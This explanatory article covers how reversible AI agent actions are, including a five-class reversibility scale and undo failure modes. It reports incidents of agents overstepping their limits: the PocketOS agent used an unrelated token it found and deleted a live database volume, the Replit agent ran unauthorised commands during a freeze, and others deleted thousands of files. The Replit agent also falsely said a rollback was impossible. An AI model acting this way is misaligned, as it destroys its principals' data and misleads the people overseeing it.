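# Reversibility of AI Agent Actions in Software, Finance, Security, Public Communication and the Physical World

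## What it means to undo an action

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. Each request it sends to a program, service or device is a tool call, which can delete a file, book a flight, change a password, post a comment or move a robot arm. Only some of these actions can be undone. The reversibility of an action is the degree to which further actions can restore the earlier state. People worked on this idea long before AI agents existed. System administrators wanted an undo command for whole servers, and researchers in automated planning (the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal) wanted to know which actions would leave a machine unable to reach its goal.

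Stopping an agent halfway through a job prevents the next tool call but does not undo the earlier ones. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides a working agent's state into two layers, the agent's context and the outside world. A program can always roll back the context, which is the text the agent has built up so far, by cutting it short, but it can roll back the outside world only in part. If an operator returns an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent will have no record of the payment, but the money will still be gone. A half-finished job can also be messier than a finished one. Engineers at NICTA (2012), an Australian research institute, found while developing a cloud product that a failure partway through a job left their resources in arbitrary states.

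Few agent designs include a way to undo the agent's actions. Of the 435 works in *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, 27 include some rollback mechanism. Some of those 27 only correct a stored fact inside the agent or reverse a half-finished task, so even fewer can undo an outside effect such as a payment or a deletion.

Undoing an action, in the strict sense, takes two forms. Restoration fully returns the affected thing to its prior state, meaning its condition just before the action. Compensation is a further action, such as a refund, that reaches an accepted equivalent at a cost. Whether either is possible depends on the means of recovery available to the principal, the person or system on whose authority the agent acts. A database administrator's agent, for example, may have access to backups that a sales clerk's agent does not. Compensation is also a weaker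 standard than it sounds, because it depends on someone accepting the result. Zhai and colleagues require the result to be acceptable under the user's revised instructions, which does not consider whether the other party to the transaction accepts it.

### The definition from planning theory

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, gave the general definition: an action is reversible when other actions can revert its effects and return to the original state. The formal version, which Morak, Chrpa and colleagues restated in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* in July 2026, is short. Write *s* for a state of the world and *a*[*s*] for the state that follows when someone does *a* in *s*. Let *A* be the set of available actions and *S* the set of states of interest. Then *a* is reversible for *S*, with respect to *A*, if for every *s* in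 *S* where *a* is possible there is a sequence π of actions from *A* such that

$$\pi[a[s]] = s.$$

Load a package onto a truck, unload it at the same place, and the package is back where it was.

Most of the difficulty in applying that formula comes from defining the set of available actions, *A*, and the state, *s*. If *A* doesn't include unloading, loading becomes irreversible, even though the package and the truck haven't changed. Similarly, an agent that has permission to delete records but not to create them can't undo a deletion, while its administrator can. The package counts as "back" only because the model tracks where packages are and ignores the fuel, the driver's time and the date. If the state included the time, no action would be reversible. Zhai and colleagues leave out the time and computing an agent uses, on the grounds that these are sunk costs with no bearing on what to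 roll back. That is reasonable, but someone has to make a similar choice before we can say whether an action can be undone.

The theory also explains why a record of the old value matters. Suppose a tool sets the thermostats in two houses to 20 degrees without recording their earlier settings, which were 17 and 23. Both thermostats are now in the same state, so any fixed undo procedure does the same thing in both houses and must be wrong in at least one. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the general result that if an action changes something whose earlier value its preconditions do not fix, no single undo policy can guarantee a return from every starting state, however high the allowed cost. Someone who remembers the earlier setting can restore it, but that record has to be kept outside the thermostat.

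Under this definition, undoing an action can take a sequence of steps rather than one opposite step, as the NICTA engineers' examples show. Attaching a disk to a running cloud machine caused no trouble, but detaching it could. Changing the rule that sets how many machines should run could start new machines, and if an administrator shut down the extras before restoring the rule, the rule would start others. The engineers' proposed remedy, which puts the definition into practice, was to save a checkpoint and give it to an automated planner as the goal. However, no planner can restore a disk that no longer exists. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes an administrator who deletes a virtual disk by mistake and loses everything on it.

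The undo window is the period after an action during which someone can still undo it. Canonaco and colleagues, who work in JPMorgan's AI research group, illustrate the effect of a closing window with a model of a shopping agent. Every step costs one unit, except returning goods, which costs ten. If an order has not shipped, the agent can restore the cart for three units by cancelling the order, searching for the item again and adding it back. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item before searching and refilling the cart, for a total of twelve units. The item may also become unavailable while the agent is trying to add it back. The model assumes that repeated tries eventually succeed, so the agent is guaranteed to restore the cart, but no fixed budget covers the worst case.

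### Three requirements and five classes

Planning theorists work in models where somebody has listed every fact and every action. An agent in an office has no such list. In a preprint of 17 November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore set three requirements for exact restoration that a person can check beforehand:

1. A version history, or a copy made before the action, holds the prior state in full.
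2. The principal can already write that state back without another person's intervention.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may hold every old value and so meet the first requirement for undoing an action, but the principal may have no right to write those values back, and a customer may already have acted on the new ones.

Class R1 on a five-step scale contains actions that change something and meet all three requirements. The examples in the table come from the authors' own registry of 536 tools. Git is a program that keeps the history of a set of files, and a commit is one entry in that history.

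| Class | Name | Criterion | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | `git_diff_staged`: shows the changes waiting for the next commit |
| R1 | Restorable | All three requirements hold | `git_commit`: adds a commit, which a further command can take off again |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | `create_table`: adds a table to a database; deleting the table can leave a small residue |
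| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | `git_reset`: clears the changes waiting for the next commit |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | `write_query`: runs a command that changes data in a database |

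The classifier grades each call by its worst effect and assigns R4 to any call it does not recognise. The grades assume that the tool does what the agent asked, so they do not cover malfunctions.

### Grading four everyday acts

An agent's edit to a private file meets the first requirement if the system saved a copy beforehand, the second if the agent has permission to write to the file, and the third if nobody else has opened the file and no other program has acted on it. An edit that meets all three is R1. Without the saved copy, the same edit is R4, because the old text no longer exists anywhere. If a colleague adds a paragraph after the edit, restoring the saved copy will erase that paragraph. Legitimate changes made after a mistaken action are called later work, and the recovery experiments include cases where a careless undo destroyed it.

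Buying a refundable ticket cannot be R1, since the airline has received the money and recorded the booking. It is R2 until the cancellation deadline, because the agent knows it can cancel and can find the cost in the fare conditions. Even a full refund compensates for the purchase without restoring the original state. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for a way to undo an action before letting an agent take it, and it counts an audit-trail entry as a kind of loss, along with a cancellation fee. After the deadline, a refund may depend on a sympathetic person at the airline, so the purchase is R3 at best.

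Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to access in R3, even a change to who may open a folder. That looks like the easiest of the four to undo, since the agent can flip the setting back a second later. But an outsider might open the folder before the agent restores the setting. Restoring it would then keep out only later visitors, and the act would have become a disclosure, which is R4. A less obvious risk is that an agent can remove its own right to change the setting and so fail the second requirement. Still, R3 seems harsh for a folder that one trusted colleague could open for a minute. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the class combines recovery that really needs a human with a blanket rule about access and availability.

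Published schemes disagree about how to classify an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi grade it R4 because its purpose is to put content in front of an outsider, and deleting the stored message doesn't change what the customer read. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes (no change to the world, reversible, compensable, irreversible) and list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Both gradings are coherent, but they differ on whether the reader's knowledge is part of the state. A correction repairs a wrong meeting time quite well but does nothing for a leaked price list, and a classifier given only "send email" cannot distinguish these cases. R4 is therefore the safer default for deciding in advance what an agent may do alone.

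Undoing an action is harder once other people have seen its effects, a problem that predates AI agents. Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* describes a mail server that an operator could repair after a mistake, with users' logged interactions then replayed on the repaired system. The software also had to track where the new history differed from what people outside had already seen, and compensate for those differences. *Task-State Governance*, a 2026 design for agents that operate ordinary screens, similarly separates what can be undone from what cannot. It treats typing in a draft field as reversible, and ticking a box on a form as reversible until someone submits the form, but a completed payment or a deleted account archive as irreversible. Its rollback dialog marks the steps it cannot repair, so that users don't mistake a restored screen for a full undo.

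### What the classes do not measure

Reversibility is not a measure of harm. If an agent mistakenly cancels a traveller's refundable ticket on the morning of a funeral, the traveller gets the money back in full but misses the funeral. An email to a customer with a misspelt greeting is R4 but does little harm. Waghmare and Sufi note that an action that someone can compensate may still cause serious harm before the compensation arrives, and they do not offer the classes as a replacement for judging severity or checking authority. Kang and colleagues likewise warn that their score grades recoverability, not the overall safety of an action or the user's consent to it.

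The scale is new. It comes from a preprint by Two Much Labs, a company in Singapore, and every entry in the evaluated registry has draft status. The authors drafted the labels with AI assistance, and one of them then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. He settled on a rating for 148, of which 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher on the scale. The authors acknowledge that this is a poor test of accuracy, since the reviewer was neither independent nor blind to the suggestions. It does show that the scheme is weakest at R1, the class for exact restoration. All 31 tools with a draft label of R1 were in the sample, and only one kept it. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The authors attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might have observed a change and who can carry out the recovery.

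## The PocketOS database deletion and what backups recovered

The deletion of PocketOS's live database in April 2026 shows how much can depend on who can restore the data. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. It kept the database with Railway, a cloud provider, on a volume, which is a disk rented over the network. An AI agent deleted the volume on 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, spent the weekend helping customers rebuild three months of records by hand. On Sunday, Railway restored the data from a copy that Crane could not access himself.

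### The deletion

The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day, before he knew whether the data could be recovered. He was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that its login details didn't match what a service expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set about deleting a storage volume, apparently to fix the mismatch.

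To do that it needed a token, a secret string that authorizes a program to act on an account. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web addresses for their services and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent one request, `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier, to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands. Railway's software carried out the request without asking for confirmation, deleting the volume that held the live database. By Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that Railway listed for the volume disappeared with it.

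When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model composed this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the request, although a wrong guess does fit what happened. One rule barred destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover deleting a cloud volume. Crane says the listed rules match both Cursor's documented instructions and those his team had written.

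Crane complained that every Railway token effectively gives full control of the account. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab answered the following week, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to end up with. Those limits mostly control where a token works rather than what it can do there. To change the live project's web addresses, Crane's team would still have needed a token for that project, and that token could presumably have deleted the live volume too.

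### The old copy and the rebuilt bookings

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. He restored it, and by the time he posted his account, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. On Saturday morning, people had arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, which processed their card payments.

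This worked because each booking had left traces in systems that the agent never touched. Data that existed only in the database could not be rebuilt this way. PocketOS's newest customers were also missing from the restored database, although they still existed at Stripe, which kept billing them. Crane expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks.

Engineers judge a backup by its recovery point and recovery time. The recovery point is the moment to which the backup returns the data, so anything entered between then and the accident is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system running again. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to run a practice restore and record both. Recovering from Crane's own copy took under 30 hours and left three months of data missing.

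Railway's copy did far better on the first measure. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reported only that Railway had recovered "a more recent backup", which would allow for some loss. None of these accounts gives the copy's age. If Railway made it the night before, Friday's bookings would have been missing until someone re-entered them.

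The two-day recovery is more awkward for Railway, because the restore itself took only half an hour. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, and Crane gave the same figure. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper and Abdelwahab within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted in his post an early reply from Cooper that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Neither Abdelwahab's post nor Cooper's statement explains that delay.

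### Why the backups seemed to vanish

The backups that Crane could no longer see were snapshots, each a record of everything on a volume at one moment. Railway's snapshots are incremental, so a customer pays only for the data unique to each one and can afford to keep many. Railway keeps daily snapshots for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months.

Snapshots let an operator restore yesterday's version after a faulty program corrupts some records, but they are much less useful when the volume is deleted, because the provider may delete the snapshots with it. Railway had listed this limitation on its backup page by February 2026, and Crane quoted it in his post. He argued that a copy that disappears with the original should not count as a backup.

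The usual protection against losing the volume is an off-site copy, stored separately from the original, and Railway turned out to have such copies. Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps what it calls disaster backups for hardware failures and natural disasters, whether or not customers have set up their own backups. He said Crane's backups had seemed to vanish because the request triggered a cascading delete, which removes an item and everything recorded as belonging to it. This made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services.

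The case leaves customers unsure whether they can rely on Railway's disaster backups. PocketOS recovered data from them, but Railway does not tell customers to expect this. Its current guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that after someone deletes a volume or a project, only off-site copies the customer has made will survive.

For an off-site copy, the guide recommends a logical dump, which exports the database's contents to a file that the customer can load into another database anywhere. A small scheduled program can make one every night. With nightly dumps, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings, and Crane could have started the restore himself. The guide's sample script can send the file to storage at Railway or to any compatible store elsewhere. A store outside Railway would have been safer in this accident, because a token with power over the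 whole account might also have reached the storage at Railway.

Point-in-time recovery narrows the gap further. A database logs every change, so if the provider keeps that log along with occasional full copies, an operator can load a copy and replay the changes up to a chosen minute. Railway's version keeps roughly four weeks of history and can restore a database to the moment just before a bad command. The history starts only when the customer turns the feature on, so turning it on after an accident can't recover the lost data.

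Restoring a backup can also cause data loss. When a customer restores one of Railway's snapshots, Railway removes any newer snapshots of the same volume, so a customer who chooses the wrong one can lose a better one. Point-in-time recovery builds a second database and leaves the original running, so an operator can copy back the missing rows without erasing later work.

### The same deletion with and without an undo window

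Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, is simpler than any of these. The system hides the item or marks it for removal, but destroys nothing until a set period has passed. Railway already did this for volumes that customers deleted in the dashboard, giving them 48 hours to change their minds and emailing them a restoration link. The agent's API request skipped the delay. According to Cooper, the agent had called an old endpoint (an address in the API that accepts one kind of request) to which Railway had never added the delay.

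Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, in a copy from ten days before the PocketOS deletion, warned that a delete request through the API would permanently delete the volume and all its data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that two volumes attached at the same place were stopping a database from starting. On 13 April, shortly before the PocketOS deletion, the customer removed one of them through the API, and it turned out to be the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

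The employee's reply did not mention disaster backups. Abdelwahab wrote two weeks later that Railway kept them for every customer, so a copy of antjanlaban's data may have existed when the employee called the loss permanent. The customer did not post again in the thread, which Railway's system later marked as solved for inactivity. The same request deleted PocketOS's volume, and the obvious difference is that Crane's post drew millions of views and put him in contact with the chief executive. The exchange with antjanlaban is too short to prove that this made the difference.

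Railway made two changes after the PocketOS incident. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as deletions in the dashboard already did. Railway also delays the deletion of a volume's backups, so they should no longer disappear at the same moment as the volume. It had also promised to review how customers choose a token's scope, but had not yet done so when Abdelwahab wrote. *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another thread on the support forum, includes a reply confirming the two-day delay.

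The new delay covers only one way of destroying data, as customers learned in the following weeks:

| What someone does | Way back that Railway offered |
|---|---|
| Deletes the volume in the dashboard | 48-hour window with a restoration link |
| Deletes the volume through the API, before the change in April 2026 | None, according to support |
| Deletes the volume through the API, after the change | 48-hour window |
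| Wipes the volume's contents but keeps the volume | No 48-hour window |
| Deletes the data with a command inside the running database | Only backups that the customer had set up |

The row on wiping comes from *Production Data Loss* by muckenhammer-create (2026), who had accidentally replaced a live volume on 7 May. The reply distinguished a deleted volume, which the customer could still recover, from a wiped one. The last row comes from *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* by docrocket-mad. A command had removed a business's bookings, customers and financial records from inside the database, and the owner, citing Abdelwahab's post, asked Railway to check its disaster backups. The forum reply explained that the volume was intact, that the database was working normally and had run a valid command, and that Railway could not roll back a single command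 unless the customer had backups. The owner accepted this but complained that Abdelwahab's post had suggested wider protection than Railway provides.

An agent with access to a database can delete everything in it by any of these routes, and a delay on one does not prevent deletion through the others.

### What came back in other cases

The fullest restoration among comparable cases was reported by a Railway customer, egartei5, in August 2026. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 told Railway that someone had accidentally deleted a database service. Railway had scheduled the volume for deletion but had not yet destroyed it, so the customer attached it to a new service and brought the database and website back online with the data intact. The message gives no times, but if the usual 48-hour window applied, the outage lasted less than two days. The customer also had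 to ask Railway to cancel the pending deletion, which would otherwise have permanently destroyed the volume on 12 August. The message does not mention an AI agent, so the case is evidence only about delayed deletion.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, wiped the database of a project that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent's replies included an admission that it had run unauthorised commands. Lemkin also reported that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked when he tried it. An owner who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.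 Crane faced a similar problem when the dashboard showed his backups as unavailable. In either case, asking the provider directly what has survived is safer than relying on the agent or the dashboard.

The July 2026 case had a more mixed result. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal project's live database on Supabase, a hosting service, with permission to run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, a toolkit that manages database structure, to compare two versions of the database's structure. The command needs a shadow database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds for the comparison. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead, and Prisma emptied that database and began to rebuild it from an outdated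 set of instructions.

The reset affected all 22 tables. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with 21 comparison set-ups, the user accounts and the reviews. Two tables vanished altogether because the outdated instructions did not include them. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and, as with PocketOS, from records in other systems that filled some of the gaps, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. The whole account comes from one developer's post, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

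This accident is harder to prevent than the PocketOS one because the command's name, `prisma migrate diff`, suggests that it only compares things, so a reviewer who checked tool calls by name might well have approved it. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, Will Madden (2026) reports that version 8 of the toolkit removes both the shadow database and the command that resets a database. Prisma is describing its own product, but the change removes the mechanism behind this accident.

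In the fourth case, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed the new season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition, because the finished edit had disappeared. The channel announced the move in October 2026, from 22 November to some time in 2027. The newspaper Aftonbladet cited sources who blamed an AI agent with access to a server at Mastiff, the production company. Aftonbladet estimated that several hundred days of work were lost and that several hundred people would have to help redo it, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The backup system had also failed. Only the raw footage survived, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* also reported.

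It is doubtful that an AI agent deleted the season. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a spokesman first blamed a technical fault, and the channel said it knew nothing of an AI agent. Then the programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an agent had acted on its own and pointed to the failed backup. Finally, the channel announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, to be the cause. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, Lindqvist's remarks did not rule AI out. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, but the evidence that an agent was responsible comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, and the channel denying it has some interest in protecting its supplier.

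The editors will produce another season, but they will not recover the old one, because the raw footage does not record the thousands of choices they made about what to cut and in what order. A database rebuilt from payment records has the same problem to a smaller degree, since someone can check whether a booking is correct.

### The agent's failures and the backup's failures

The PocketOS agent made its own mistakes. It strayed from the job Crane had given it, used a token it had found elsewhere, and deleted something without checking what it was. In other incidents, the Replit agent ignored a freeze, and Claude Opus 5 treated a live database as scratch space. Crane also accepted part of the blame, telling one critic that the company's mistake was "having a production key on our computer".

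Abdelwahab argues that agents make such errors worse because they tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person stops and asks for help. He gives no data for this. The July 2026 agent is a counterexample, since it stopped within minutes and told the developer what it had done.

The data seemed irrecoverable because of Railway's backup design, not because of these mistakes. On 13 April another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same request, with no sign that an agent was involved, and was told that nothing could be done. In both cases the request used a route to deletion that had no delay, and the snapshots the customer could see were deleted with the volume. The 48-hour window in the dashboard would have let Crane recover his data that Friday without Railway's help. A more careful agent would have made his accident less likely, but would not have helped the customer who made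 the same mistake.

By Waghmare and Sufi's requirements, the deletion was R3, recoverable with the help of an outside party, although it must have looked like R4 to Crane on Friday evening. It met the first requirement because a full copy existed, at least if Railway's copy was as complete as the company claims. It failed the second because Crane could not write the data back without Railway's help, and the third because customers and their clients had already seen the empty records. Under the dashboard's old terms, a deletion would also have met the second requirement, and only the third would have depended on how fast Crane noticed.

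Even a complete restore from Railway's copy could not undo the time and effort people had already spent dealing with the deletion. At best, someone could compensate them for it. The rental businesses had spent a Saturday doing emergency manual work. Crane told the same critic, in a reply that PC Gamer quoted, that he had been up for two days straight, and he had already contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his post.

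The recovered data also arrived after customers had started working in the old copy. By Sunday they had entered new and reconstructed bookings, so replacing that copy with Friday's database would have erased that work. Someone had to merge the two, and Abdelwahab's post does not explain how.

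## Undo commands tested on files, Git, databases and browsers

PocketOS had to combine a restored database with the bookings its customers had entered since the accident. Programmers face a smaller version of this problem whenever several people change the same files and one change turns out to be wrong. They usually fix it with a version control system such as Git, which keeps a history of changes. Coding agents use Git too, so people often try a Git command first when an agent has damaged a project.

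### What Git keeps and what it can lose

Each Git commit stores a snapshot of the project, and GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* (2015) covers the commands for going back to an earlier one. Git does not change old commits. Even `git commit --amend`, which appears to edit the latest commit, writes a new one and leaves the old one in place, according to the programming blog The Universe of Discourse (2022).

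A programmer who regrets the change can find the old commit through the reflog, a log of the commits that each branch (a named line of work) has pointed to. Deleting a branch also deletes its log, as Wizard Zines' *the reflog* points out, and the reflog can't restore a dropped stash, a set of changes that someone put aside and then discarded. The last resort is `git fsck`, which can find stored commits that nothing points to any more. Git eventually deletes these commits. A lesson from GFZ Potsdam (2021), a German research centre, gives their lifetime as about two weeks, which is safer to assume than the blog's description of old commits as staying in the repository forever.

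Uncommitted work has much less protection. According to Git's manual, it is probably gone for good once lost. The command `git add`, which marks a file for the next commit, also stores a copy of its contents, so CodeRefinery's *Undoing and recovering* treats an added file as recoverable even without a commit. Git keeps no copy of a file that was never added. Some undo commands also destroy uncommitted work. They return a project to its last commit by discarding every later edit to the files Git tracks, so an agent that used one to clean up after itself would also erase its owner's uncommitted edits.

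Teams usually keep a shared copy of their Git repository on a service such as GitHub. An ordinary upload, or push, adds commits to that copy, but a forced push replaces the server's version of a branch with the sender's. Any commits that a colleague had uploaded but the sender didn't have then disappear from the branch. The colleague probably still has them on another machine, so the team can restore them if somebody notices. CSIRO Data School's *Undoing things* advises against rewriting commits after pushing them.

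### The loss of 48,218 files

Git normally keeps a project's history in a `.git` folder inside the project. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted much of a live project and most of that folder. The post has since disappeared, and all the press accounts rely on it. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something": Claude confesses after deleting 48 thousand files), noted that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

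The developer had asked the agent to make eleven repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a "mirror", a test copy of the project. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

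The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reported that the agent had written its script to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but that precaution did not cover junctions. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

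The script had also deleted the parts of `.git` that held the stored file contents, the branches and the reflog. The index, Git's list of the files it tracks, survived with 7,221 entries, so Git could still list the file names but could not restore their contents. `git fsck` would have been useless, since it searches the store that the script had emptied. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Commenters suggested file-recovery software and Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps earlier versions of files, but no account reports that either worked. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* reported that there was no firm information on how much the developer recovered.

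The commenters mainly complained that the developer should have been pushing the project to GitHub regularly, and Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) likewise distinguished a local Git repository from an independent backup. Regular pushes would have helped, but only with the files Git was tracking. Git was tracking 7,221 files, and the script deleted 48,218. Some of the difference must be Git's own internal files, and the rest would be files that nobody had added.

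Claude Code's own undo could not have helped either. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user request, and the `/rewind` command returns the files to it. The checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude Code's file-editing tools, not files that a shell command changes or deletes. They also miss most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control as well.

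Other owners have recovered deleted files because copies survived elsewhere. Claude deleted developer Sebastien Guillemot's 700 GB home directory while testing a script meant to clean up safely after agents. The test correctly identified the directory as a dangerous target, but the clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and Nix, a tool that rebuilds software set-ups from written descriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes how Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos instead of some temporary files. The agent used the terminal, which bypasses the Trash. Standard recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped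 the owner restore the photos through an iCloud Drive feature.

### Six ways an undo command can fail

In these accidents the record that an undo needed was either missing or somewhere else. An undo can also fail when the record is there and the command runs without an error. Waghmare and Sufi, whose preprint set out the five reversibility classes, tested this with files, Git, web browsers and SQLite, a program that keeps a whole database in one file. They carried out an action, ran an undo and compared the result with the prior state. Their results and the accidents above suggest six ways an undo can fail:

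1. The record is incomplete, so the undo brings back only part of the prior state.
2. Context is missing: the command is right in the usual situation and wrong in the present one.
3. Somebody has done later work, and the undo destroys it.
4. The action triggered side effects that the undo does not reach.
5. The undo window has expired.
6. Outside observers have already seen or used the changed state.

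### Later work

Suppose an agent saves a copy of an order form and then changes the delivery date by mistake. A colleague corrects the price. The agent notices its error and restores the copy, which also erases the colleague's correction.

| Moment | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saves a copy | Delivery: 3 March | Contact: Ana | Price: 400 |
| Agent edits line 1 | Delivery: 3 May | Contact: Ana | Price: 400 |
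| Colleague edits line 3 | Delivery: 3 May | Contact: Ana | Price: 450 |
| Agent restores its copy | Delivery: 3 March | Contact: Ana | Price: 400 |

The form now exactly matches the saved copy of its earlier state, so comparing the two would reveal no error, even though the colleague's correction is gone and the form shows the wrong price.

The planning theorists' condition for an undo π is π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*, where *a* is the action and *s* is the original state. It assumes that nothing happens between the action and the undo, so it misses the case where a colleague corrects the form after the agent edits it. If *w* is the colleague's correction, the form is in the state *w*[*a*[*s*]] when the agent comes to undo its edit. Everyone wants *w*[*s*], the original with the correction applied, but restoring the copy produces *s*, which loses the correction.

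A three-way merge can reach *w*[*s*]. It compares the saved copy, the form as the agent left it and the current form. On line 1, only the saved copy differs from the agent's version, so the merge takes the saved line. On line 3, only the current form differs, so the merge keeps the colleague's price. If both differ on the same line, the merge stops and leaves the choice to a person. But the merge compares only the text, not its meaning. If the colleague had raised the price because delivery had slipped to May, the merged form would combine the March date with the May price.

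Waghmare and Sufi ran this kind of sequence on four versions of a text file, which differed in their characters and line endings. They tried three policies: restore the whole saved copy regardless, restore it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, or attempt a three-way merge. All four versions gave the same results:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
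|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No undo; both edits stay | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | No undo; both edits stay | No undo; both edits stay |

These nine combinations account for 36 of the study's 48 observations. In the other twelve, the system failed to save a copy beforehand and, as designed, blocked the agent's edit, so there was nothing to undo. Restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work in all eight trials with a later edit. This was to be expected, because a full restore also replaces changes made after the copy was saved. The eight trials show how work can be lost but don't measure how often agents would destroy it in a real office. The edits were also made one after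 another, so the study did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change while the undo is running.

The database version is harder to repair. An agent created a table in SQLite, someone else added a row to it, and the agent undid its action by deleting the table. In both trials, this returned the database to its original state but also deleted the row. The state *w*[*s*] doesn't exist in this case, because the row can't be added without the table. A guard that refused to delete the table kept the row but left the agent's table for a person to deal with.

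In Git, the usual way to undo the latest commit is a soft reset to `HEAD~1`, the commit before it. After a contributor had added a commit on top of the agent's, this command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake there. The contributor's file stayed on disk. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the error, again by blocking the undo.

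A more precise undo worked better. It used a value saved from a database row before the change and a reverse command that applied only if the row still held the agent's value. The command restored the old value when nobody else had touched the database and when someone had edited a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the command matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

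### Incomplete records and missing context

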